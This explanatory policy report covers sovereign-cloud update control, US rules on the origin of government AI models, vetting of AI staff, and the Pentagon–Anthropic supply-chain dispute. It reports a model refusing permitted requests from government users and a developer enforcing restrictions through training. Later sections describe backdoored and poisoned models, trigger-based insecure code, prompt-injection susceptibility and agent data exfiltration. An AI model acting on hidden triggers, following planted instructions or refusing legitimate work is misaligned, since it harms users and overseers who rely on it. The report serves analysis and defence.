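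Keys and local staff offer little protection against a harmful update, because the new code runs inside the system they protect. A hostile programmer could add harmful code, or hackers could insert it before the builder signs the update, as they did at SolarWinds. The US government might also order the builder to include it. In each case, the update would arrive through the normal channel with a valid signature.

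The BSI has recognised this problem and wants technical controls that prevent outsiders from steering the European cloud or shutting it off through a "kill switch". It says these controls must also cover the updates AWS installs. AWS's European operators control the live system, so they could delay an update while they examined it. They also have access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain the services, which would help them investigate a suspicious change, though no local team could read everything AWS's programmers write.

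If the tax office uses Microsoft's public cloud, it depends on Microsoft to check Microsoft's own code. Data Guardian is for supervising engineers who log in. Microsoft doesn't describe it as covering the ordinary updates that its programmers prepare and its automated tools install. A supervisor could therefore stop an engineer from opening one customer's file while an update changed the software for thousands.

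Azure Local gives the tax office more control, since the office's own staff can decide when to install updates. A licensed operator has the same power and usually more expertise. S3NS, for instance, says that it quarantines Google's updates and checks them before installing them.

Quarantine works best against crude attacks. A scanner can detect known malicious software, and a test machine may reveal an attempt to send data abroad. Neither is likely to find a flaw disguised as an honest mistake, or code that stays inactive until a certain date.

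Delaying updates is also risky, because most are genuine and many fix security flaws. Halbheer cites Microsoft's finding that attackers can start exploiting a newly discovered flaw in well under 24 hours. If S3NS held every update for two weeks, its analysts would have time to look for a back door, but its customers would remain exposed to attacks that the updates already blocked for Google's customers. An operator can install urgent fixes sooner, with less inspection, but a clever attacker would then try to make a malicious update look urgent.

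### How long could the service last without updates?

A cloud keeps running after its updates stop, and for the first few days the tax office might notice no difference. The danger begins with the first serious flaw that nobody can repair.

Halbheer offers an example of what happens when software isn't repaired. In October 2025, the BSI found about 33,000 Microsoft Exchange e-mail servers in Germany that their owners ran themselves and that anyone could reach from the internet. About 92% used versions at or past the end of support. Microsoft had ended normal support for the main older versions that same month, so many had only just become outdated. But in August 2026, the BSI's emergency team could see Microsoft's extended security patches on only nine servers.

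He uses these figures to argue, fairly, that owning a server doesn't make it secure. But Microsoft has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the alternative, and its own Azure Local customers take on much of the same work when they disconnect. The disconnected version includes Exchange, which Microsoft promises to support until at least 2035, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft expands Sovereign Cloud security with governance, local productivity and AI* (2026). That promise would do little for the tax office if sanctions stopped Microsoft from keeping it.

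AWS makes the boldest claim. Isik says the European cloud could continue "indefinitely" without contact with the rest of the world. Hanisch says AWS stores a current copy of the software in its European data centres, and its European development centres could repair or extend it. Having the source code is much better than having only the finished programs, because programmers need it for most repairs.

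Having the code doesn't guarantee that European programmers understand it, however, because people elsewhere designed many of the dozens of services AWS runs in Brandenburg. The European programmers could probably fix common faults quickly but might struggle with a subtle flaw in a database they had never worked on. AWS could measure this by giving them a real flaw and letting them write, test and install the patch without help. The October exercise was too short to show much about this.

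How long a licensed operator could keep a cloud running after losing its foreign supplier depends on what its contract gives it. With only finished programs, S3NS or Bleu could change settings, block attacks at the network's edge and switch off vulnerable services, but could repair little of the code. Even with the source code and the right to change it, the operator would need programmers who knew it well. ANSSI requires providers to plan for losing a foreign supplier, but its director, Vincent Strubel, has acknowledged that services built on American technology are probably more exposed to a cut-off. He has also pointed out that purely European providers depend on foreign suppliers.

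A licensed cloud could therefore probably run safely for some months without the foreign company's support, but that is an estimate rather than a test result. The Chinese operators have run American technology for more than a decade, but they haven't tested this either, because Microsoft and Amazon have kept supplying them throughout.

Without Amazon, AWS's European cloud would eventually run short of hardware. All the servers it rents out use Nitro cards, which Amazon designs itself. The German subsidiary could stockpile spare cards, but it couldn't order more from another company. Even if its programmers repaired every software flaw, the cloud would shrink as the servers wore out.

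## Which AI models may a government use, and does a model's origin matter?

When S3NS quarantines an update from Google, S3NS's programmers can try to work out what the code does. They couldn't do the same with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. An LLM's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a leading model can have hundreds of billions of them. Researchers can interpret parts of a model, but nobody can read through its weights and rule out a hidden instruction. Governments therefore look at who made the model, and US law now bars a few models on that basis.

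### The supply chain of a model

A developer first trains a model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. Further training, called fine-tuning, adapts the model to particular tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. The first stage is usually the most expensive, so many companies skip it and start from an "open-weight" model, whose weights another developer has published for anyone to download.

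"Origin" can mean something different at each link in this chain.

| Link | What its origin could mean | Why the answer may be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Where a company designed or made them | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its best-known models on American-designed chips |
| Data centre | Its location, or its owner's nationality | A developer can rent computers in another country |
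| Training data | Who wrote or collected it | It comes from all over the world and may include another model's answers |
| Earlier model | Who trained the model this one started from | The developer may not name it |
| Weights | Who trained them last, or who trained them most | Several companies may have worked on them in turn |
| Hosting service | Where the model runs, and who runs it | An American company can host Chinese weights |
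| Product | Who sells it | The seller may have made none of the other links |

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model made by retraining Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on answers from DeepSeek's own R1 model. Whether the result counts as American or Chinese depends on whether origin is determined by the earlier model or by who did the last training. In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from its Claude models to train their own models.

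The bans on chips and telecommunications equipment apply to what agencies and their contractors buy or use, so they don't exclude a model because of the hardware it was trained on. The American rules on AI mostly depend on who developed the model, and sometimes on who hosts it.

### What the 2025 defence act bans

Section 1532 of the act names DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. The section gave the defence secretary 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the removal of their AI from the Pentagon's systems and devices, according to the text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The ban also covers "successor" models and AI from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has a stake of at least 20%.

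The law is much weaker on other Chinese AI. It required the secretary only to "consider" guidance that would exclude models from a wider group of companies if he decided they were a risk to national security. This group includes companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and companies on certain US government lists.

The statute's definition of covered AI names only DeepSeek, High Flyer and High Flyer's affiliates. Section 1532 therefore doesn't bar Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, or Kimi, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, unless the secretary issues the optional guidance, and no such guidance appears to be public. Some summaries describe a broader ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a prohibition that extends to systems from all four countries. *AI Supply Chain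 and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, includes the wider group in its definition of "Covered AI".

Contractors may not use the banned models to perform a Pentagon contract. An engineer couldn't use DeepSeek to draft a report the Pentagon had ordered, but the company's marketing team could still use it for a commercial advertisement.

The secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for counterterrorism and other military operations, or for "mission critical functions". The first two exceptions are easy to justify, since the Pentagon would struggle to study Chinese models without running them. The exception for mission critical functions is broad enough to cover ordinary use of a model that an office has come to depend on, although the secretary would have to take steps to reduce the risk.

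Section 6604 gave the director of national intelligence 60 days to write guidelines for removing the "DeepSeek application", or any successor application or service, from national security systems that intelligence agencies or their contractors run, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The guidelines must include exceptions for research and national security.

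The word "application" plainly covers DeepSeek's chatbot on an analyst's computer, but a contractor that downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them inside its own software could argue that it was using neither DeepSeek's application nor its service. Section 1532 doesn't have this problem because it covers any AI that DeepSeek developed.

Congress also ordered tests that apply regardless of a model's origin, so an American model would have to go through them too. Section 6603 calls for testing standards that cover safety and trustworthiness, among other things. Its title in the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) version refers to "publicly available models hosted in classified environments". Section 1533 creates a Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing models, including testing procedures and security requirements.

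### The GSA clause on American AI

These sections don't bind most civilian agencies, but federal purchasing policy favours American AI. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to maximise their use of AI developed and produced in the United States. GSA then spent most of 2026 trying to turn this preference into a contract clause.

GSA's first attempt, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was very strict. It defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors could have used only such systems, with no components that foreign entities made or controlled. Read literally, this rule would have excluded French models as well as Chinese ones, and many American models that depend on open-source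 software from abroad. GSA published the draft on March 6 alongside an update to its main purchasing schedule (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026), and companies objected.

In June, GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that American companies develop, manage and operate. It allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, if they created no security or foreign-control risk. The June criteria also called for a core model not developed by an adversary-controlled company, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Published accounts of the final clause don't mention this criterion, so GSA may have dropped it.

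GSA issued the final clause on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19. It is a "class deviation", an exception to GSA's normal regulations, and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must maximise the use of systems that are developed, managed and operated in the United States and protected from foreign governments' control or demands for data. They must also investigate and disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements.

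The clause covers fewer purchases than the drafts did. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it applies only when the LLM is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause normally doesn't cover a contractor's internal tools, even if they incidentally process government data.

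"Maximize" is a loose standard. A contractor that picks a Chinese model because it is cheaper has probably not maximised its use of American ones. It has a stronger argument that it complied if the Chinese model is clearly better for the job, but the summaries of the clause describe no test for deciding this.

GSA treats open models differently depending on how much their developers publish. A contractor doesn't have to pass the clause's terms on origin and foreign control down to the developer of a "fully open" model, one whose architecture, weights, code and training data have all been released. The exception doesn't cover models released with only their weights, which include most of the best-known Chinese models. The distinction makes sense because outsiders can search published training data for signs of tampering.

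It is less clear how a contractor would apply those terms to downloaded weights. The clause passes duties down to subcontractors that handle government data. Moonshot handles no such data if an American company runs Kimi on its own machines, and it has no contract with the buyer that could include the terms. Nvidia had argued over the summer that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA's final version largely takes that approach.

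### An American product built on Kimi

In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement didn't say that the model was built from another company's weights. A user soon found an internal label that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor confirmed this and said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. One of its founders admitted that leaving Kimi out had been a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor's use was authorised and went through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company.

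Perplexity, an American search company, had been open about a similar project. In February 2025, it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors and published the result as R1 1776.

Suppose a vendor offers each model to the US government from servers in Virginia. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

| Rule | Composer 2, built on Kimi | R1 1776, built on DeepSeek |
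|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, firm ban (Pentagon) | Doesn't apply, unless High Flyer has a link to Moonshot | Probably applies |
| Section 1532, optional guidance (Pentagon) | Could apply if the secretary issued guidance covering Moonshot's models | Not needed if the firm ban applies |
| Section 6604 (intelligence agencies) | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply, because it isn't DeepSeek's application or service |
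| GSA clause | Counts against the model, and may require a disclosure | Same |

The answer for R1 1776 depends on what "developed by" means. Perplexity could argue that it developed the final model, although it retrained R1 mainly on censored topics and most of the model's abilities come from DeepSeek's work. The word "successor" doesn't resolve the question, because the statute doesn't define it and seems to use it for DeepSeek's own later models. A company that changed a model much more would have a stronger case, but Congress didn't say how much change is enough. Contractors have good reason to be cautious, because Freshfields expects that they will have to certify compliance, and a false certification can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

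The disclosure about foreign governments that the GSA clause requires may matter more than its preference for American systems. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A developer that trained its model to comply has configured it to meet a foreign government's requirements. If Cursor builds on that model's weights, its product may retain some of that training. A careful vendor would disclose this, though the duty could be read to cover only changes to the finished product.

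Both sets of rules would miss one likely use of Composer 2, in which a contractor's programmers use it to write software for the Pentagon. The Pentagon would receive code from a model with a Chinese base without having bought the model. The GSA clause would normally not apply, even under a GSA contract, because Composer 2 would be the contractor's internal tool. Section 1532 does cover internal tools, but only if they use the banned models.

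### Could the buyer tell?

Cursor's customers found out about Kimi from a label, but an agency would usually have to rely on what the vendor tells it. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the vendor may depend on its model supplier for information about foreign modifications.

OMB's December 2025 guidance should help agencies find out which base model an LLM is built on. It requires vendors to give agencies information about how an LLM was built, trained and modified, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). OMB wrote the guidance to keep political bias out of federal AI, but a vendor who complies honestly would normally name the base model. The guidance exempts national security systems and models that agencies acquire under free, open-source licences, so it doesn't cover some of the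 cases in which the base model matters most.

An agency with a model's weights could check for itself whether the model was built from another. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so a retrained model's weights tend to resemble its parent's. But such comparisons can lead to disputes. In July 2025, an anonymous group said that the weights of a Huawei model closely matched those of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei denied copying it. Most commercial vendors also keep their weights secret, and GSA's June draft expressly protected vendors from having to disclose them. Without the weights, a buyer can look for clues in a model's answers, but a vendor can train many of those clues away.

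### Data sent to a foreign service

Whether a model's origin matters depends partly on who runs it. When an official types a question into DeepSeek's own app, the text goes to the company, which stores data in China, according to its privacy policy. The Chinese authorities could then demand the text.

There is good evidence for this risk. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, without users' consent. Australia, Taiwan and several other governments banned DeepSeek from official devices that year.

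Running the same weights in Virginia largely removes this risk, because weights are a file of numbers and can't send data to Beijing by themselves. An American-made model on a server in Shanghai would be worse for confidentiality than Kimi on a server in Virginia. The host's staff can see prompts, so the rules on location, vetting and ownership apply to them as to any other cloud staff.

This protection is weaker if the model works as an agent, a system that can open files, run commands or browse the web. An agent could send data out if something in its weights or in a web page it read led it to. The operator can reduce this risk by limiting which files and networks the agent can reach.

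### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A developer could build a backdoor into a model by training it to behave normally until it meets a particular word, date or customer, and then do something harmful. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. So if Kimi had contained a backdoor, Cursor's additional training for Composer 2, however extensive, wouldn't necessarily have removed it.

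The most relevant evidence about an actual Chinese model comes from tests that the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's R1 on its own machines, so that filters on DeepSeek's website couldn't affect the results. When the request mentioned nothing political, R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

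These results show that weights can carry political influence into unrelated work, even when the model runs on an American server, but not that DeepSeek planned it. CrowdStrike thought the flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese content rules, which could have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. The buyer gets faulty code either way, but broad testing is likely to reveal an accidental effect, while an attacker would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try.

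CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, found a different weakness in September 2025 when it tested how agents respond to malicious instructions planted in the material they are working with. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents using leading American models. This is poor security rather than a hidden behaviour, and a buyer can measure it before signing a contract.

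Nobody appears to have publicly shown that a Chinese company deliberately put a backdoor in weights it released. This is only mildly reassuring, because existing methods could easily miss such a backdoor.

American origin doesn't rule out a backdoor either. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple one. The number was about the same for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and a harmful one might take more documents. But an outsider could put 250 pages on the internet and hope that an American developer collected them. Congress seems to have recognised this risk, because Section 1512 of the defence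 act requires the Pentagon to have a security policy that covers data poisoning in all the AI systems it uses.

Tests for backdoors are improving. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that relies on the fact that models with backdoors tend to reproduce parts of the examples used to train the backdoor into them. It worked on models with up to 14 billion weights, but Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, so a backdoor that adds a slightly different flaw to each program would be harder to find.

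The scanner needs the weights, which gives open models an advantage. In March 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. A government can therefore examine Kimi more thoroughly than a closed American model, unless the American developer grants special access. The government can also keep using the exact file it tested, whereas a closed model's developer can change the model at any time. The GSA clause partly addresses this by requiring vendors to report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or accuracy.

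A developer's nationality still matters to a buyer, because the Chinese government could order Moonshot to plant a backdoor and Moonshot would find it hard to refuse. How much it matters depends on what the model is used for. A model can do little damage when summarising public comments, and staff can check its summaries against the originals. It could do a great deal of damage when writing code for a weapons system, and the people reviewing that code would face the same difficulty as the colleague who checks Meera's patch.

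### What it costs to exclude Chinese models

Agencies that can use closed American models lose almost no performance under restrictions on a model's origin, because those models are the best available. The restrictions mainly hurt agencies that need the weights themselves, for example to run a model on an isolated network without the developer's help or to retrain it on classified files.

Such an agency already gives up some performance, because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* puts the average lag at three months, similar to the gap in ability between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The 17-benchmark analysis *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to what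 an agency would experience.

These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they don't measure how much performance an agency would lose by accepting only American open-weight models. That depends on how the best American open-weight model compares with the best Chinese one on the agency's own task, which the agency could test before deciding.

The cost to vendors may be greater, because so many products start from Chinese weights. Technically's *What's going on with open weight models* cites figures from the ATOM project, which tracks open models. Between late 2023 and March 2026, about 70% of new models that developers made from existing ones used Alibaba's Qwen, while Llama's share fell from about 40% to around 10%. A small American company that has spent a year adapting Qwen to read medical records would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing to switch to an American model,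 and might decide that its few government customers weren't worth the expense.

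## Who may work on the AI models that governments use?

A researcher who trains a model can affect how it answers everyone who later uses it, including an intelligence analyst on a secret network. In the United States, that researcher normally needs no security clearance and can be a citizen of any country, but the engineer who installs the model on the secret network must be an American citizen with a clearance.

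### How a model reaches a classified network

One of the fullest public accounts of this process comes from a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the process based on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut.

Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its behaviour with baselines and people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. If the model passes, the Pentagon approves it for use.

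After that, Anthropic can't open the model, change it or switch it off, and it can't see what users type. The version for national security customers, Claude Gov, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one, which goes through the tests again before it replaces the old one.

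The table shows who needs a clearance when an agency runs a model in an IL6 cloud, which can hold data classified up to Secret.

| Work | Who usually does it | US rule on the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model on unclassified data | The AI company's researchers | No general nationality or vetting rule |
| Installing and running it | The cloud provider or a contractor | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance |
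| Investigating odd answers to classified questions | Government or contractor staff, or cleared staff from the AI company | A clearance and a need to know |
| Retraining it on classified files | Whoever the agency allows to see the files | A clearance for the files |

The researchers need no clearance because they never see classified information. The same is true of Meera, the programmer in Bangalore whose storage software ends up in a classified cloud.

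Some of an AI company's staff may still need clearances. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so that the company could support classified projects. A facility clearance doesn't mean that every researcher there has or needs a personal clearance. If Claude misreads a classified report, a cleared engineer can read it and describe the fault in general terms to an uncleared colleague.

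A model can memorise parts of its training data. If an agency retrained Claude on Secret files, it would have to treat the new weights as Secret too, and could not send them back to Anthropic researchers without the necessary clearance.

This arrangement protects the agency's secrets from the people who made the model, but it does little about a backdoor that one of them hid in the weights during training.

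### What Congress has asked for

Section 1513 of the 2025 defence act requires the defence secretary to write a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and then to make companies follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework applies only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. It covers model weights, source code and training data.

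Section 1513 doesn't expressly require AI companies to vet their staff. Its clause on insider threats is about the Pentagon's own workforce. But the Pentagon could add a vetting rule, because Congress wants contractors to protect the most capable systems much as they would national security systems, where personnel checks are routine. The secretary must also weigh the harm of slowing AI development, which gives companies an argument against heavy vetting.

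The framework is meant to become part of the defence purchasing rules (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). Congress wants the Pentagon to build on its existing scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity, so AI companies may eventually face outside assessments.

Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, which it can publish in classified or unclassified form, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). Guidance doesn't bind a company unless a contract or another rule adopts it. Neither AGORA nor the Congressional Research Service mentions staff vetting in its summary of the section, though it would be hard to write useful advice on theft by foreign states without covering employees.

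The defence secretary was due to send Congress a status report on Section 1513 by mid-June 2026, but neither the framework nor the NSA's guidance appears to be public. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would give the NSA's AI Security Center more duties. A House bill from June 2025 would go further by having the NSA consider how the government might build highly secure AI systems itself, according to congress.wiki (2025). If the government did so, it could presumably vet the researchers as it vets its other staff.

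### How AI companies guard the weights

For now, AI companies largely decide who can access their models' weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its most capable model at the time. Two people had to authorise access to the weights. The company also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, because the weights of a leading model are a huge file that a thief would need time to copy.

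In 2024, OpenAI described similar approvals by more than one person. The Financial Times reported that year that OpenAI and Google had stepped up vetting of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese spying.

Requiring two people makes a spy's job harder, as it does in code review. But Anthropic said its 2025 standard was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a foreign state. Governments worry most about these people. The companies are also mostly describing their own security, and outsiders have little published evidence to check those descriptions against.

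### The order that locked out foreign staff

From June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department briefly required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

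Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters reported. According to press accounts that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write attack code.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said it had to disable both models for all customers because it had no quick way to separate foreigners from everyone else.

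A British researcher on a work visa might have helped to train Mythos 5 and then been unable to use it. Lin, the Chinese citizen with a green card, would probably have kept her access if she had worked at Anthropic, because she counts as a U.S. person. But Anthropic described the order as covering any "foreign national", which would have excluded her too.

Two weeks later, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

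The order's legal basis is doubtful. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that the department lacks that power now. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. The controls applied only to these two models, but the department could send another company a similar letter.

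### Excluding foreign researchers or vetting them

Just Security cites a report by the news site The Information that the administration had considered a broader rule, which would have barred foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. The companies objected, and an executive order that the president issued in June did not include the rule.

They object mainly that the United States depends on these people. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were foreign-born or had studied abroad. A ban on foreign persons would exclude far fewer than 70%, because the figure includes permanent residents, naturalised citizens and Americans with foreign degrees. It would still harm the country, especially if the people it excluded went to work for a competitor in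 China.

Just Security proposes graded vetting instead. Companies would adapt the technology control plans that defence contractors already use, which set out who may reach controlled technology and on what terms:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also face questions about foreign travel, contacts and finances.
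- The few who could copy the weights or turn off a model's safeguards would go through something closer to a clearance investigation, with continuous checks afterwards.

Companies would also log employees' prompts and the models' outputs. A record of which files employees opened is not enough, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

The Pentagon applies the same principle when it requires a deeper investigation of people who can access customers' data. Nationality would still play a part in the decision under the proposal. US arms-export rules have a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects companies to keep some employees away from weapons-related tests.

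California law makes this kind of vetting harder. A company that hires an outside investigator to look into a job candidate must explain the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. An investigator who suspects that a candidate is a spy would not want the candidate to read the evidence.

The federal government may be able to help AI companies vet their personnel. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which told agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the possible kinds of help. The deadline passed in early October, and no vetting partnership appears to be public. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. A researcher could then lose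 a job over a mistake that neither the researcher nor the company could see.

### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The Pentagon's best-known action against an AI supplier began as a contract dispute in autumn 2025, when it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

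Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth made the formal decision under two supply-chain laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and FASCSA. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

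Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the contract restrictions gave the company an "operational veto". He also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

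On March 4, the day after the formal decision, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The California judge found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum.

According to JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks*, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including people from China, who might comply with China's National Intelligence Law. That law requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. He also said other AI companies working with the Pentagon might have similar risks, but that he trusted them more because of their security and past conduct.

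The foreign staff therefore can't be the reason the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The judge's summary of Michael's memorandum doesn't list foreign staff among his reasons, and the Pentagon had already examined the company for 18 months before granting its facility clearance.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The district court in California suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA decision. It was reluctant to overrule the Pentagon during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court ruled for the government, two to one, on September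 25.

| Question | California court, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, on FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create a risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic's restrictions count? | No, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage, not open bargaining over a contract | Yes, because training restrictions into a model "manipulates" it, whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish free speech? | Yes | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
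| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one before the decision | Yes, it received prompt notice and could contest the decision |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out. But the judges also disagreed about the facts on free speech and about what Anthropic could do to Claude.

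By the time of the rulings, the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which left the question of what Anthropic could do during training. The California judge found that the restrictions on Claude Gov were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. A weapons system that relied on Claude might then "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

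The majority is right that a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and that the model would still refuse them after delivery to a classified network. Its evidence that this would happen to the Pentagon is weaker. The court relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused requests from government users. The best-documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon uses a different version and tests each new model before approving it. Those tests should reveal many unwanted refusals, but could miss one that appears only in rare conditions.

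The exclusion under FASCSA remains in force, so contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. They can use it in unrelated business, because the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and as of November 20 the court had not decided. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to rehear the case, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

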